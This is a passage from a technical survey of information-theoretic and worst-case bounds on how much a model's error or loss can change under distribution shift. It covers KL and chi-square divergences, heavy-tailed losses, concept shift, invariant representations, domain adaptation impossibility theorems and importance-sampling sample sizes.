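Squared errors are usually not sub-Gaussian, even when the errors themselves are. If a regression model's errors are normal with mean zero, the squared error has a roughly exponential tail and M(c) is infinite for large c, but the interval is still finite. At its two ends, the factor v by which the mean squared error changes satisfies v − 1 − ln v = 2D, so a shift of 0.05 nats can reduce the mean squared error by at most 38% or raise it by at most 52%.

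Gourgoulias and colleagues also give a formula for any loss with an exponential or lighter upper tail. If log M(c) is at most c²σ²/(2(1 − bc)) for positive c below 1/b, the risk rises by at most σ√(2D) + bD. In the length-of-stay example, σ and b are both 1, and the formula gives an upper end of 1.37 days, compared with the exact value of 1.35. The bD term adds little when the shift is small but becomes the larger term when the shift is large.

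The first-order approximation for bounded losses, √(2VD), where V is the variance of the loss under P, also works for unbounded losses with light tails. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) proves that if M(c) is finite near zero, the ratio of the largest possible increase in risk to √(2VD) tends to 1 as D shrinks. Near c = 0, log M(c) is about c²V/2, so the upper bound is about cV/2 + D/c, which has its minimum, √(2VD), at c = √(2D/V). The tilted distribution with this c attains that minimum to first order, because its divergence is about c²V/2 = D and it raises the risk by about cV = √(2VD).

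For the length-of-stay model, the approximation gives 0.68 to 1.32 days. Both numbers are slightly too low because the loss is skewed: it has a long tail of large errors but cannot fall below zero. Gourgoulias and colleagues derive a correction that adds one third of D times the skewness times the standard deviation to both ends. Here the skewness is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the corrected interval is 0.717 to 1.350 days. The exact interval is 0.716 to 1.350 days.

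These methods also work for averages over many patients. If N patients are independent under P and the divergence for the whole group is N × D, then log M(c) for their average loss is N times the single-patient value at c/N. The factors of N cancel, so the interval for the average is the same as for one patient with divergence D. Pinsker's inequality allows the average error rate to change by √(ND/2), which exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out for a hundred patients at 0.05 nats each. The interval holds even if the patients are dependent under Q, as when an outbreak brings in related cases. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) extends this argument to physical systems whose particles interact under P as well.

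M(c) can be hard to estimate in practice. Gourgoulias and colleagues calculate that the sampling variance of the estimate grows exponentially with c, and larger shifts require larger values of c. A worse problem is that the average of exp(c × loss) over a finite test sample is always finite, even when M(c) is infinite. Test results alone therefore cannot establish that the tail is light enough, and developers need another reason to believe it, such as a physical limit on the loss.

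### Only the upper end needs a light tail

The theorem assumes that M(c) is finite on both sides of zero, but each end of the interval uses only one side. If the loss is never negative, exp(−c × loss) is at most 1 for every positive c, so its average under P is always finite. The lower bound

R_Q ≥ −(log E_P[exp(−c × loss)] + D)/c

therefore holds for any non-negative loss, however heavy its tail. It even holds when R_P is infinite.

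A simpler version needs only a finite average squared loss. For any non-negative x, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Substituting c × loss for x and choosing the best c gives

R_Q ≥ R_P − √(2 E_P[loss²] D)

When the loss is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so this bound becomes the refined floor R_P − √(2R_P D) for error rates.

The floor is always valid, but it can be vacuous. With the best c, it is positive only when D is below −ln P(loss = 0), the same threshold as for error rates. For the length-of-stay model, an error of exactly zero has probability zero, so the floor never reaches zero, and at 1 nat it is about 0.16 days.

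The upper end has no such guarantee. For example, a model that approves payments might have a loss in dollars that exceeds L with probability L⁻³ for every L of at least 1, which is a power law with exponent 3. The expected loss is $1.50, the variance is 0.75, and a loss above a million dollars has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so no realistic test would contain one.

Now let Q raise the probability of a loss above a million dollars to 10⁻³, without changing the mix of examples above or below that threshold. The divergence is that of two coins:

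D(Q‖P) = 0.001 × ln(10⁻³/10⁻¹⁸) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹⁸)) ≈ 0.0345 − 0.0010 = 0.034 nats

The expected loss under Q is at least 0.001 × $1,000,000, or $1,000, but the formula √(2VD) gives an upper end of about $1.72. The approximation does not apply because M(c) is infinite for every positive c. The developers could not have noticed this from the calculation, because the variance is finite.

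The worst case is higher than $1,000. Giving a probability of 0.0006 to losses above a billion dollars takes about 0.032 nats and makes the expected loss at least $600,000. In general, moving a small probability q to losses above L takes about q ln(q/p) nats, where p is their original probability, and adds about qL to the expected loss. Under a power law, ln(1/p) grows only as fast as the logarithm of L, so the expected loss added per nat has no limit. With an exponential tail, ln(1/p) grows in proportion to L, so the nats required grow along with the added loss. The tail does not affect how low the expected loss can go. Applied after subtracting the $1 minimum from every loss, the simpler floor shows that a shift of 0.034 nats cannot bring the expected loss below about $1.24.

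Tails other than power laws can cause the same problem. *What's in a ball?* shows that distributions with tails heavier than exponential, such as the lognormal, have alternatives with infinite averages at arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, let the logarithm of the loss have a standard normal distribution under P. The average loss is 1.65, and the average of every higher power of the loss is also finite. A second distribution, with density 1/x² for x above 1, has an infinite average, but its divergence from P is only ½ ln(2π), or 0.92 nats. Mixing 1% of it into P gives a Q within 0.0092 nats of P whose average loss is still infinite. Mixing in a smaller proportion reduces the divergence, but the average remains infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same failure for the reward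 scores used to train language models.

One response is to cap the loss. With a cap of $10,000, the bounded-loss interval applies again, but only to the capped loss. It doesn't bound how far losses can exceed the cap, and *What's in a ball?* objects that the choice of cap is always somewhat arbitrary.

### The chi-square alternative

A different response is to measure the shift with a divergence that penalises large density ratios more heavily. The chi-square divergence is

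χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²]

In the payments example, Q makes losses above a million dollars 10¹⁵ times as common. The KL divergence includes the logarithm of this ratio, weighted by 0.001, whereas the chi-square divergence includes its square, weighted by 10⁻¹⁸, and comes to about 10¹². A chi-square divergence of 0.034 would limit the probability of such a loss under Q to about two in ten billion.

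Weiss, Lancho and colleagues (2023), in *A Bilateral Bound on the Mean-Square Error for Estimation in Model Mismatch*, use this divergence to bound the mean squared error of one particular estimator. They call the true distribution P and the distribution assumed by the designer Q, so their χ²(P‖Q) is χ²(Q‖P) here. With the letters translated, and with MSE_P and MSE_Q for the mean squared errors in training and deployment, their theorem is

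|MSE_Q − MSE_P| ≤ √(Var_P(squared error) × χ²(Q‖P))

They derive it from a variational formula for the chi-square divergence, which plays the same role as the Donsker–Varadhan formula does for KL. A direct proof takes two steps. Since dQ/dP − 1 has average zero under P,

R_Q − R_P = E_P[(dQ/dP − 1) × (loss − R_P)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this average is at most the square root of the product of χ²(Q‖P) and the variance of the loss. The proof works for any loss, not only squared error.

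The bound requires a finite variance instead of a finite moment generating function. For mean squared error, the squared error must have finite variance, so the error itself needs a finite fourth moment. This is a much weaker condition than an exponential tail, but some power laws still fail it. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that if the probability of a loss above L falls like L to the power −β under P, the largest probability possible within a fixed chi-square divergence of P falls like L to the power −β/2. An exponent of 3 can therefore drop to 1.5, which still gives a finite average loss, but an exponent of 2 can drop to 1, which is too low for a finite average. The variance under P also becomes infinite at an exponent of 2.

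The table compares the highest possible risks for five losses. For small changes in the density ratio, the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the table pairs a chi-square divergence of 0.1 with a KL divergence of 0.05.

| Loss under P | R_P | Highest R_Q at D(Q‖P) = 0.05 | Highest R_Q at χ²(Q‖P) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Square of a standard normal error | 1 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
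| Lognormal | 1.65 | infinite | 2.33 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 1.5 | infinite | 1.77 |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 2 | infinite | infinite |

The finite entries in the last column are exact worst cases. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when dQ/dP − 1 is proportional to loss − R_P, so under the worst shift the density ratio dQ/dP increases linearly with the loss instead of exponentially. This shift is possible as long as the ratio is never negative. Reaching the lower bound would require a ratio that decreases linearly with the loss. For an unbounded loss, that ratio would eventually become negative, so the lower bound is valid but never exact.

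The chi-square divergence also has a weakness, because it can be enormous for modest shifts. Katsoulakis and colleagues list the ordering D(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) ≤ χ²(Q‖P), so a small chi-square divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small chi-square divergence. Across independent parts, the KL divergences add, while the values of 1 + χ² multiply. If the brightness of each of the thousand pixels is normally distributed and only its average changes, a total KL divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a chi-square divergence of e²⁰ − 1, or about 485 million.

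Weiss and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing the distributions of the squared error under P and Q instead of the data distributions. By the data-processing inequality, the chi-square divergence between the error distributions is never larger than the one between the data distributions. But estimating the distribution of deployment errors requires deployment labels, and a developer with those labels can often estimate the deployment risk directly. The theorem is more useful when the divergence can be calculated from a physical model of the mismatch.

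Their examples come from signal processing, where such models exist. In one, a receiver estimates a signal using a slightly wrong direction for its source. For direction errors within a 10° range, the upper bound follows the true mean squared error closely. The lower bound is uninformative because a wrong direction can only raise this receiver's error above its design value. In the other, an estimator of a pulse's arrival time assumes a pulse 10% wider than the real one. Both bounds are informative here, and together they capture the sharp fall in error as the signal becomes stronger. The misspecified Cramér–Rao bound, the usual bound for mismatched models, is not a valid lower bound for this estimator when the signal is weak.

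The receiver example also shows when the KL bound is better. Its errors are normal in both training and deployment, and only their variance changes. If the mean squared error rises by 50%, the chi-square divergence is 0.155 and the chi-square upper bound allows a rise of 56%. If the mean squared error doubles, the chi-square divergence is infinite, so that bound gives no limit. The KL divergence is only 0.153 nats, and the Donsker–Varadhan bound allows exactly a doubling, because the new error distribution is an exponential tilt of the old one.

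Neither KL nor chi-square divergence is ideal for tails between exponential and power-law. Around a lognormal distribution, a finite KL divergence permits infinite averages, while a finite chi-square divergence rules out every power law, even though there is often too little data to tell a power law from a lognormal. *What's in a ball?* constructs intermediate divergences that permit power-law tails but keep the worst-case average finite. The user chooses which moment of the loss must remain finite, and the divergence depends on the shape of P's tail. The paper applies one to a distribution fitted to solar particle events, which matter for spacecraft design. The worst-case average is infinite under KL and finite under the new divergence, but the finite value depends on an assumption about the tail that is hard to confirm from the data.

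## Proofs that changed labels force error on any model

For models that output probabilities, a natural unbounded loss is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gave the right diagnosis a 90% probability has a loss of 0.105 nats, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats. Log loss needs no tail condition, because the KL divergence is an exact term in the average loss rather than a bound on it.

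Suppose a model assigns a probability m to each whole example. Its expected log loss in deployment is

E_Q[−ln m] = H(Q) + D(Q‖m)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the loss of a model that matches Q exactly. If the model matches P instead, its loss is H(Q) + D(Q‖P), so D(Q‖P) is its excess loss, the part that a perfect model of Q would avoid.

When we again consider only the diagnoses, a model that matches NIH gives pneumonia a probability of 1.2%. At Mount Sinai its expected loss is 1.52 nats, of which 0.64 is entropy and 0.88 is excess. A model that matches Mount Sinai has a loss of 0.64 nats there, with no excess. At NIH, where the diagnoses are easier to predict, its loss is only 0.43 nats, even though 0.36 of that is excess. A lower bound on the excess therefore doesn't rule out a lower total loss after the shift.

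### Why covariate shift alone adds no excess

A diagnostic model does not predict which images a hospital will take. It gives m(y|x), the probability of label y for image x, and its expected log loss in deployment is

E_Q[H(Q_{Y|x})] + E_Q[D(Q_{Y|x}‖m(·|x))]

The first term is label noise, which remains even for a model that predicts the exact probability of pneumonia for every image. The second term is the excess loss. If the model matches P_{Y|x}, the excess equals the label term of the chain rule, without the input term. Under covariate shift, the excess is then zero. The image distributions at NIH and Mount Sinai are at least 7.5 nats apart, but that distance alone would add no excess loss to such a model.

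The total loss can still rise under covariate shift, because the new hospital may see more ambiguous images. The argument also requires the model to match P_{Y|x} on every kind of image in deployment, including kinds that were rare in training. Suppose 1% of training images are of a kind with a 90% probability of pneumonia, and the model gives them 50%. The excess loss on each such image is 0.368 nats, which adds only 0.004 to the training average. If half the deployment images are of that kind, it adds 0.184 to the deployment average, 50 times as much. A model that gave these images the correct 90% would have no excess loss on them before or after the shift.

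Concept shift is different, because no single set of label probabilities can match two hospitals that disagree.

### A floor under the sum of two excess losses

Federici and colleagues turn this into a theorem about every model. They pool the training and deployment examples and let t be 1 for an example from training and 0 for one from deployment. Their other symbols, with ε_P and ε_Q added here for the two excess losses, are:

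- ε_P and ε_Q are the model's excess log losses under P and under Q.
- I(y;t|x) is the conditional mutual information between label and origin: the average number of nats that t reveals about the label of an example whose input is already known. It is their measure of concept shift.
- α is the smaller of the two shares in the pool, so it is at most ½.

Their Proposition 1 is

ε_P + ε_Q ≥ I(y;t|x)/(1 − α)

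The proof compares three probabilities for each example's label: the true one in the set it came from, the true one in the pool, and the model's. The logarithm of the first over the third equals the logarithm of the first over the second plus the logarithm of the second over the third. Averaging over the pool, with w for the share of training examples, gives

w ε_P + (1 − w) ε_Q = I(y;t|x) + (KL divergence of the pooled label probabilities from the model's)

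The last term is never negative, so the left side is at least I(y;t|x). Both w and 1 − w are at most 1 − α, so the left side is also at most (1 − α)(ε_P + ε_Q). Dividing by 1 − α gives the result.

In an example without inputs, label 1 has probability 0.9 in training and 0.6 in deployment, and the two sets have equal weight. The pooled probability of label 1 is 0.75, the mutual information is 0.063 nats, and 1 − α is ½, so the two excess losses sum to at least 0.127 nats.

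| Model's probability for label 1 | Excess in training | Excess in deployment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (matches training) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 0.75 (matches the pool) | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.127 |
| 0.60 (matches deployment) | 0.226 | 0 | 0.226 |

The pooled prediction attains the bound. This always holds with equal weights, because the last term of the identity vanishes when the model matches the pool. The proof works for any w, but unequal weights can only weaken the bound on the sum. If 90% of the pool came from training, the same two distributions would give a lower bound of 0.029 nats.

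The forced loss concerns probabilities and need not change any decision. A classifier that always answers 1 makes the fewest possible mistakes in both settings. Its error rate rises from 10% to 40% because the labels become noisier.

Concept shift can also come from how data are selected, without any change in medicine or biology. Federici and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cholesterol from blood pressure, fitted to patients who complained of chest pain. When applied more widely, the model overestimates cholesterol at every blood pressure, because the patients were selected for chest pain, which is related to cholesterol.

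Developers cannot escape the bound by discarding the features responsible for the disagreement. Doing so sometimes reduces the concept shift to zero, because the labels given the remaining features are the same in both settings. But the theorem measures excess loss against the best prediction from all the features, and a model that ignores some of them loses whatever information they carried. The sum of its excess losses in the two settings still cannot fall below the bound. Discarding the wrong features can even increase the concept shift in those that remain.

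### Representations that hide the hospital

Developers often have unlabelled images from the new hospital. A popular way to use them is to train a network that converts each image x into a list of numbers z, called a representation, so that z has the same distribution at both hospitals. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict from z which hospital an image came from, and the developers adjust the first network until the discriminator fails. A classifier trained only on labels from the training hospital then predicts the label from z.

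*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a representation that gives training and deployment inputs the same distribution forces error on any classifier that uses it. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Deployment inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both places. The representation z adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input, so both become uniform between 0 and 1. The label is then 1 for z above ½ in training, but for z below ½ in deployment. Whatever a classifier predicts from z, it is wrong in exactly one of the two places, so its two error rates sum to 1 and a classifier with no training errors is always wrong in deployment.

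The original inputs never overlap, so x already reveals where the example came from and t adds no information. There is therefore no concept shift in Federici's sense. The alignment created the conflict: with z as the input, concept shift reaches its maximum of ln 2, and Proposition 1 gives a lower bound of 1.39 nats on the sum of the excess losses.

Their general theorem uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, the average of the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. They measure it in bits, so that it never exceeds 1, and its square root d_JS obeys the triangle inequality. Write P_Y and Q_Y for the distributions of labels and P_Z and Q_Z for the distributions of representations. If d_JS(P_Y, Q_Y) is at least d_JS(P_Z, Q_Z), then

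R_P + R_Q ≥ ½ (d_JS(P_Y, Q_Y) − d_JS(P_Z, Q_Z))²

where R_P and R_Q are ordinary error rates. The condition matters, because squaring a negative difference would produce a positive floor that nothing supports.

The proof goes from the true training labels to the true deployment labels in three steps:

1. From the true to the predicted labels in training, the distance is at most √R_P.
2. From the predicted labels in training to those in deployment, it is at most d_JS(P_Z, Q_Z), by the data-processing inequality, since the same classifier acts on both representations.
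3. From the predicted to the true labels in deployment, it is at most √R_Q.

The triangle inequality bounds d_JS(P_Y, Q_Y) by the sum of these three distances. The theorem follows because (√R_P + √R_Q)² is at most 2(R_P + R_Q). Converting the images with a different network at each hospital does not avoid the bound, since the proof only requires the hospitals to use the same classifier.

The original theorem covers two classes and labels that the input fully determines. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any number of classes and to noisy labels.

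### How tight the theorem is

Suppose the representation has exactly the same distribution in training and deployment, while the share of positive labels rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The JS divergence between the two label distributions is 0.147 bits, so by the theorem the training and deployment error rates must sum to at least 0.073.

A simpler argument gives a much larger lower bound. Since the representations have the same distribution in training and deployment, the classifier predicts positive at the same rate r in both. Each mistake changes the count of positives by one, so each error rate is at least the gap between the predicted and true positive rates. The sum of the two error rates is therefore at least |0.5 − r| + |0.9 − r|, which is never below 0.4. It can equal 0.4, for instance if the classifier makes no mistakes in training and wrongly labels 40% of all deployment examples negative.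 The theorem's bound is correct here, but it is less than a fifth of the best possible bound.

The bound is loose partly because the last line of the proof is exact only when the two error rates are equal. If the training error is zero, the triangle inequality directly gives a deployment error of at least 0.147, while Tachet des Combes and colleagues state a bound half as large for the same case. The rest of the looseness comes from the JS divergence, which is smaller than the difference in label rates.

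For a representation that is only partly aligned, the simpler argument generalises to

R_P + R_Q ≥ V(P_Y, Q_Y) − V(P_Z, Q_Z)

where V is the total variation distance. The JS theorem can then be the better of the two. Let positive labels be absent in training and make up 10% of deployment, and let the representation be a single yes-or-no feature, present in 45% of training examples and 55% of deployment examples. Both total variation distances are 0.1, so their difference is zero, while the JS theorem gives a floor of about 0.010. JS divergence gives more weight to a change from never to sometimes than to an equal change near one half.

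Both bounds compare only label rates. In the example with shifted intervals, half the labels are positive in each place, so both bounds are zero even though the true sum is 1. Zhao and colleagues note this limitation of their own theorem.

They also trained such networks on three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This pattern is consistent with alignment eventually forcing errors, but it is weak evidence for the theorem because the proof covers only two classes, the paper does not compare the decline with a calculated lower bound on error, and overtraining can lower accuracy for other reasons.

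A model can still have low error at both hospitals when their label rates differ, if images with pneumonia have the same distribution of z at both hospitals and so do images without it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this condition generalized label shift. They prove that the two error rates then sum to at most twice the classifier's worst error rate for any single class in training, because each hospital's error rate is a weighted average of the same per-class error rates. If the classifier errs on at most 5% of each class, its error is at most 5% at any prevalence. This is consistent with the JS theorem because a hospital with more pneumonia has more pneumonia-like representations, so the distributions of z differ. Following this reasoning, Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweighted the training classes before aligning the representations, which improved three standard methods,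 especially when the label rates were far apart.

### People who respond to the model

So far the deployment distribution Q has not depended on the model, but a lender's model can change Q because applicants adapt to it. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes an applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt. The model penalises debt more than it rewards savings, so the applicant uses the savings to repay half the debt. This may also affect whether the applicant would repay a loan, so both inputs and labels can shift.

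For a model with two classes, they prove that

max(R_P, R_Q) ≥ ½ (change in the rate of positive labels − change in the rate of positive predictions)

where each change is an absolute difference and Q is the distribution that the model itself brings about. The proof is the simple argument about label rates: the two errors sum to at least the expression in brackets, so the larger is at least half of it. If the share of applicants who would repay rises from 50% to 70% and the approval rate rises from 50% to 60%, the lender's model has an error rate of at least 5% either before or after people respond.

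A second version replaces the change in predictions with the total variation distance between the inputs. It still depends on what the inputs and labels will be after people respond, although the paper presents it as computable before deployment. A lender needs a theory of how applicants will behave to calculate either version, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

The paper then considers two special kinds of shift. For covariate shift, it lists conditions that make the floor positive. In effect, the true rate of positives must rise by more than the predicted rate because the model underestimates the chance of a positive label on the inputs that become more common. This is consistent with the result for log loss, since the conditions describe a flawed model or noisy labels, and the floor applies to the whole error rate, including error from noise.

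Under label shift, where the inputs within each class stay the same, their floor is

½ × |change in the rate of positive labels| × (1 − |true positive rate − false positive rate|)

Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the model approves 90% of those and 30% of the rest, for an error rate of 20%. In one of the paper's models of behaviour, a class grows in proportion to the model's accuracy on it, so the share who would repay rises to 56.25%. The floor is 1.25%, but the same numbers give the exact new error rate, 18.75%, which is slightly lower than before. For a perfect classifier, the floor is correctly zero.

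In simulations, the lower bounds were of the same order of magnitude as the errors on three of the four artificial datasets. Chen and colleagues also ran a simulation that started from more than 300,000 real credit records, and the lower bounds were again positive. But the borrowers' responses were simulated, and the paper leaves experiments with real people to future work.

### How the error divides between training and deployment

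All of these theorems limit a sum or a maximum, so a model can satisfy them by making its errors in training. In the case with identical representations and label rates of 0.5 and 0.9, a classifier that always predicted positive at a rate of 0.9 could be perfect in deployment and wrong on 40% of training examples. Developers would normally reject such a model, and that is what gives the theorems force in practice. A low training error leaves the rest of the sum to deployment:

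| Training error R_P | Floor on R_Q from the JS distances | Floor on R_Q from the label rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 40% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 39% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 35% |
| 15% | 0 | 25% |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

For log loss, accepting a slightly higher training loss can reduce deployment loss by much more. When the label's probability is 0.9 in training and 0.6 in deployment, a model that predicts 0.87 instead of 0.9 has an excess loss of 0.004 nats in training, but its excess loss in deployment falls from 0.311 to 0.227 nats.

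Developers can estimate a training error rate from a labelled test sample, but excess log loss is harder to estimate because the measured loss includes label noise. If the true probability of label 1 is 0.9, even a perfect model has an expected loss of 0.325 nats. A measured loss of 0.33 could therefore come from a nearly perfect model or from a worse model tested on less noisy labels.

The floors for aligned representations also require evidence that the alignment worked. A discriminator that fails to distinguish the hospitals may be weak, and underestimating the distance between the representations makes the floor too high. The label rate in deployment is also unknown. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate it without deployment labels by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class in training and in deployment, but their method assumes generalized label shift. If the representations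 are perfectly aligned, the classifier predicts each class as often in deployment as in training, so the method would estimate a label rate of 0.5 even if the rate had risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

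## Proofs about regions the training data missed

Errors can be unavoidable even when no label changes, because a training sample may contain no examples of some kind of input. Suppose one chest X-ray in a million shows a certain implant. Developers train a model on a million X-rays, none of which shows the implant. A clinic where half the patients have the implant then uses the model. The developers have no evidence about what pneumonia looks like next to the implant.

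The two-world argument turns this into a lower bound. Let A be the set of images with the implant. The argument compares two worlds whose labelling rules agree on every image outside A and disagree on every image in A. Within each world, the same rule holds in training and in deployment, so the shift is a covariate shift. A training sample without images from A is the same in both worlds, so it produces the same model. On any image in A, that model is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its two deployment error rates therefore sum to at least Q(A), so the larger is at least Q(A)/2.

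In the example, Q(A) is 0.5, so whenever the sample misses A, the model's error is at least 25% in one of the worlds. A million training examples all miss A with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. For any learning algorithm, there is therefore a world in which its expected deployment error is at least 0.37 × 0.25, or about 9%. This is a bound in sense (c), and it shrinks quickly with more data, to about 0.001% at ten million examples.

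By the data-processing inequality, such a shift needs a divergence of at least

d(0.5‖10⁻⁶) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/10⁻⁶) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats

A small divergence, however, rules out large missed regions. If A makes up half of deployment, the same formula gives P(A) × (1 − P(A)) ≥ ¼ exp(−2D). When D is 1 nat, A must be at least 3.5% of the training distribution, and a sample of a thousand examples would almost certainly include points from A.

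### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

The clinic could send the developers unlabelled images, which would at least reveal that implants are common there. Learning from labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs is called domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make it possible:

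- Covariate shift, as in the two-world argument.
- Similar inputs: no two classifiers from a chosen class disagree much more often on one input distribution than on the other.
- A jointly good classifier: some classifier in the class has low error in both training and deployment.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a jointly good classifier are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If only covariate shift and one other assumption hold, there are input distributions on which every algorithm can fail, whatever the sample sizes. For each algorithm, some labelling rule gives it a deployment error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. (The paper uses Q for training and P for deployment.)

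In the case with similar inputs, 2,000 points are numbered in order along a line. Training uses the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and deployment uses the even-numbered ones. The classifiers are thresholds, which give label 1 to everything left of some point. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them. The numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one, so the two input distributions differ by at most 0.001 there. But the even points may all have label 0 or all have label 1. The training labels and the unlabelled deployment inputs are the same either way, so any model's error rates under the two labellings sum to 1.

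The KL divergence between these input distributions is infinite. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a very small weight in training would not change the phenomena in their examples. This holds at any fixed sample size, but when the divergence is finite, more data can eventually help. If Q is P restricted to the even points, those points make up exp(−D) of the training distribution, where D is the divergence in nats, and a single labelled one reveals which world is real. Finding one takes about exp(D) examples, or about 485 million when D is 20 nats.

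The case with a jointly good classifier builds on an example in which the labels do not change and the divergence is modest. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 everywhere else. Deployment inputs are uniform between 0.95 and 1, so the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. The threshold with the lowest training error is 0.85. It errs only on the 5% of training inputs above 0.95, but all deployment inputs fall in that range, so its deployment error is 100%. A threshold at 1 has a training error of 10% and a deployment error of zero.

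Reweighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs would lead the developers to the better threshold. Ben-David and colleagues then change only the label of the deployment inputs, to 0, which makes the unweighted threshold perfect and the reweighted one always wrong. Developers who see only training labels and unlabelled deployment inputs cannot tell the two cases apart. This change breaks the covariate shift assumption, so the proof restores it by interleaving training and deployment points between 0.95 and 1, like the odd and even points above.

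The example of the odd and even points is artificial, since no threshold fits them when the even points have label 1, but the difficulty remains under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assume covariate shift, a strong relationship between the two input distributions, and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. They prove that the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs and the number of labelled ones returns to what ordinary learning requires, although under other assumptions unlabelled data doesn't help at all.

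Later upper bounds still include the error of the best joint classifier, the one with the lowest combined error on the training and deployment distributions. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) removes another term, the lowest training error that the class can achieve, but keeps the joint error because it is unavoidable in the worst case. The joint error generally cannot be estimated without deployment labels. Stavropoulos also studies algorithms that may refuse to return a classifier when the deployment inputs look too different from the training inputs. Refusing avoids some failures, but when the algorithm does return a classifier, its guarantee still includes the unknown joint error.

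### Training only in calm periods

A region can also be missing from the training data because the conditions that produce it have not occurred yet. In *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, Poudel (2026) considers an environment that switches between calm and crisis, such as a stock market. The model learns only from calm periods, and a crisis follows with some probability. Poudel constructs two worlds that give one input different labels in a crisis, and that input never occurs in calm periods.

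If the probability of a crisis is 10% and that input makes up 30% of crisis data, it makes up 3% of deployment data, so the expected error in one of the worlds is at least 1.5%. More calm data does not lower this bound, but the bound holds only if training contains no crisis data. Otherwise, the unavoidable excess error falls roughly as one over the square root of the effective sample size, which is smaller than the number of examples because neighbouring days resemble each other. Like the impossibility theorems, the paper measures the shift by how often classifiers disagree, because the KL divergence would be infinite.

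Poudel also tested a related upper bound on 25 years of data from ten stock indices. When the calculation used the share of crisis days that actually followed, the predicted penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the change in error. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the change in that share is a factor in both quantities. When the calculation used only training data, the correlation was 0.08, and its confidence interval included zero. A classifier could separate calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but this did not help forecast how many crisis days would come.

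### How many samples are enough

Suppose the developers want to know a finished model's deployment risk. They have a labelled test sample from P and know the density ratio of every example. Importance sampling, which weights each loss by its ratio, gives the right answer on average for any sample size, but the estimate from a small sample can be far off.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about exp(D(Q‖P)) samples are necessary and sufficient. The theorem has a concentration condition: nearly all examples from Q must have a log density ratio close to its average, which is D. The necessity proof shows why a smaller sample, of size exp(D − t), fails:

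1. Let A be the examples with a log density ratio above D − t/2. By the concentration condition, A contains nearly all of Q.
2. Every example in A is more than exp(D − t/2) times as common under Q as under P, so P(A) is below exp(−D + t/2).
3. The chance that any of the exp(D − t) samples falls in A is therefore at most exp(−t/2).

The sample has then almost certainly missed nearly everything that matters in deployment, so even the estimated average of the constant 1 is close to 0. If the density ratio depends only on the inputs, the two-world argument also applies to A. With t = 6, a training sample of this size misses A with probability at least 95%, so for any learning algorithm, some labelling gives an expected deployment error of at least 47% of Q(A).

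The concentration condition fails for the implant. Half the deployment images have a log density ratio of 13.1 and the other half have −0.7, so none is near the average of 6.2. By the formula exp(D), 500 samples should be enough, but they would almost certainly include no implants.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for the estimate to converge. For an average over all of Q, the condition requires the sample size to be much larger than the density ratio of nearly every example drawn from Q. For the implant images, that means a sample much larger than 500,000.

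Effective sample size, a common check on importance sampling, can miss this problem. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines it as n divided by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights. If 500 samples contain no implants, all their weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, the best possible value. The developers can detect the problem from the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1, but only if they know the density ratios exactly and not just up to a constant factor.

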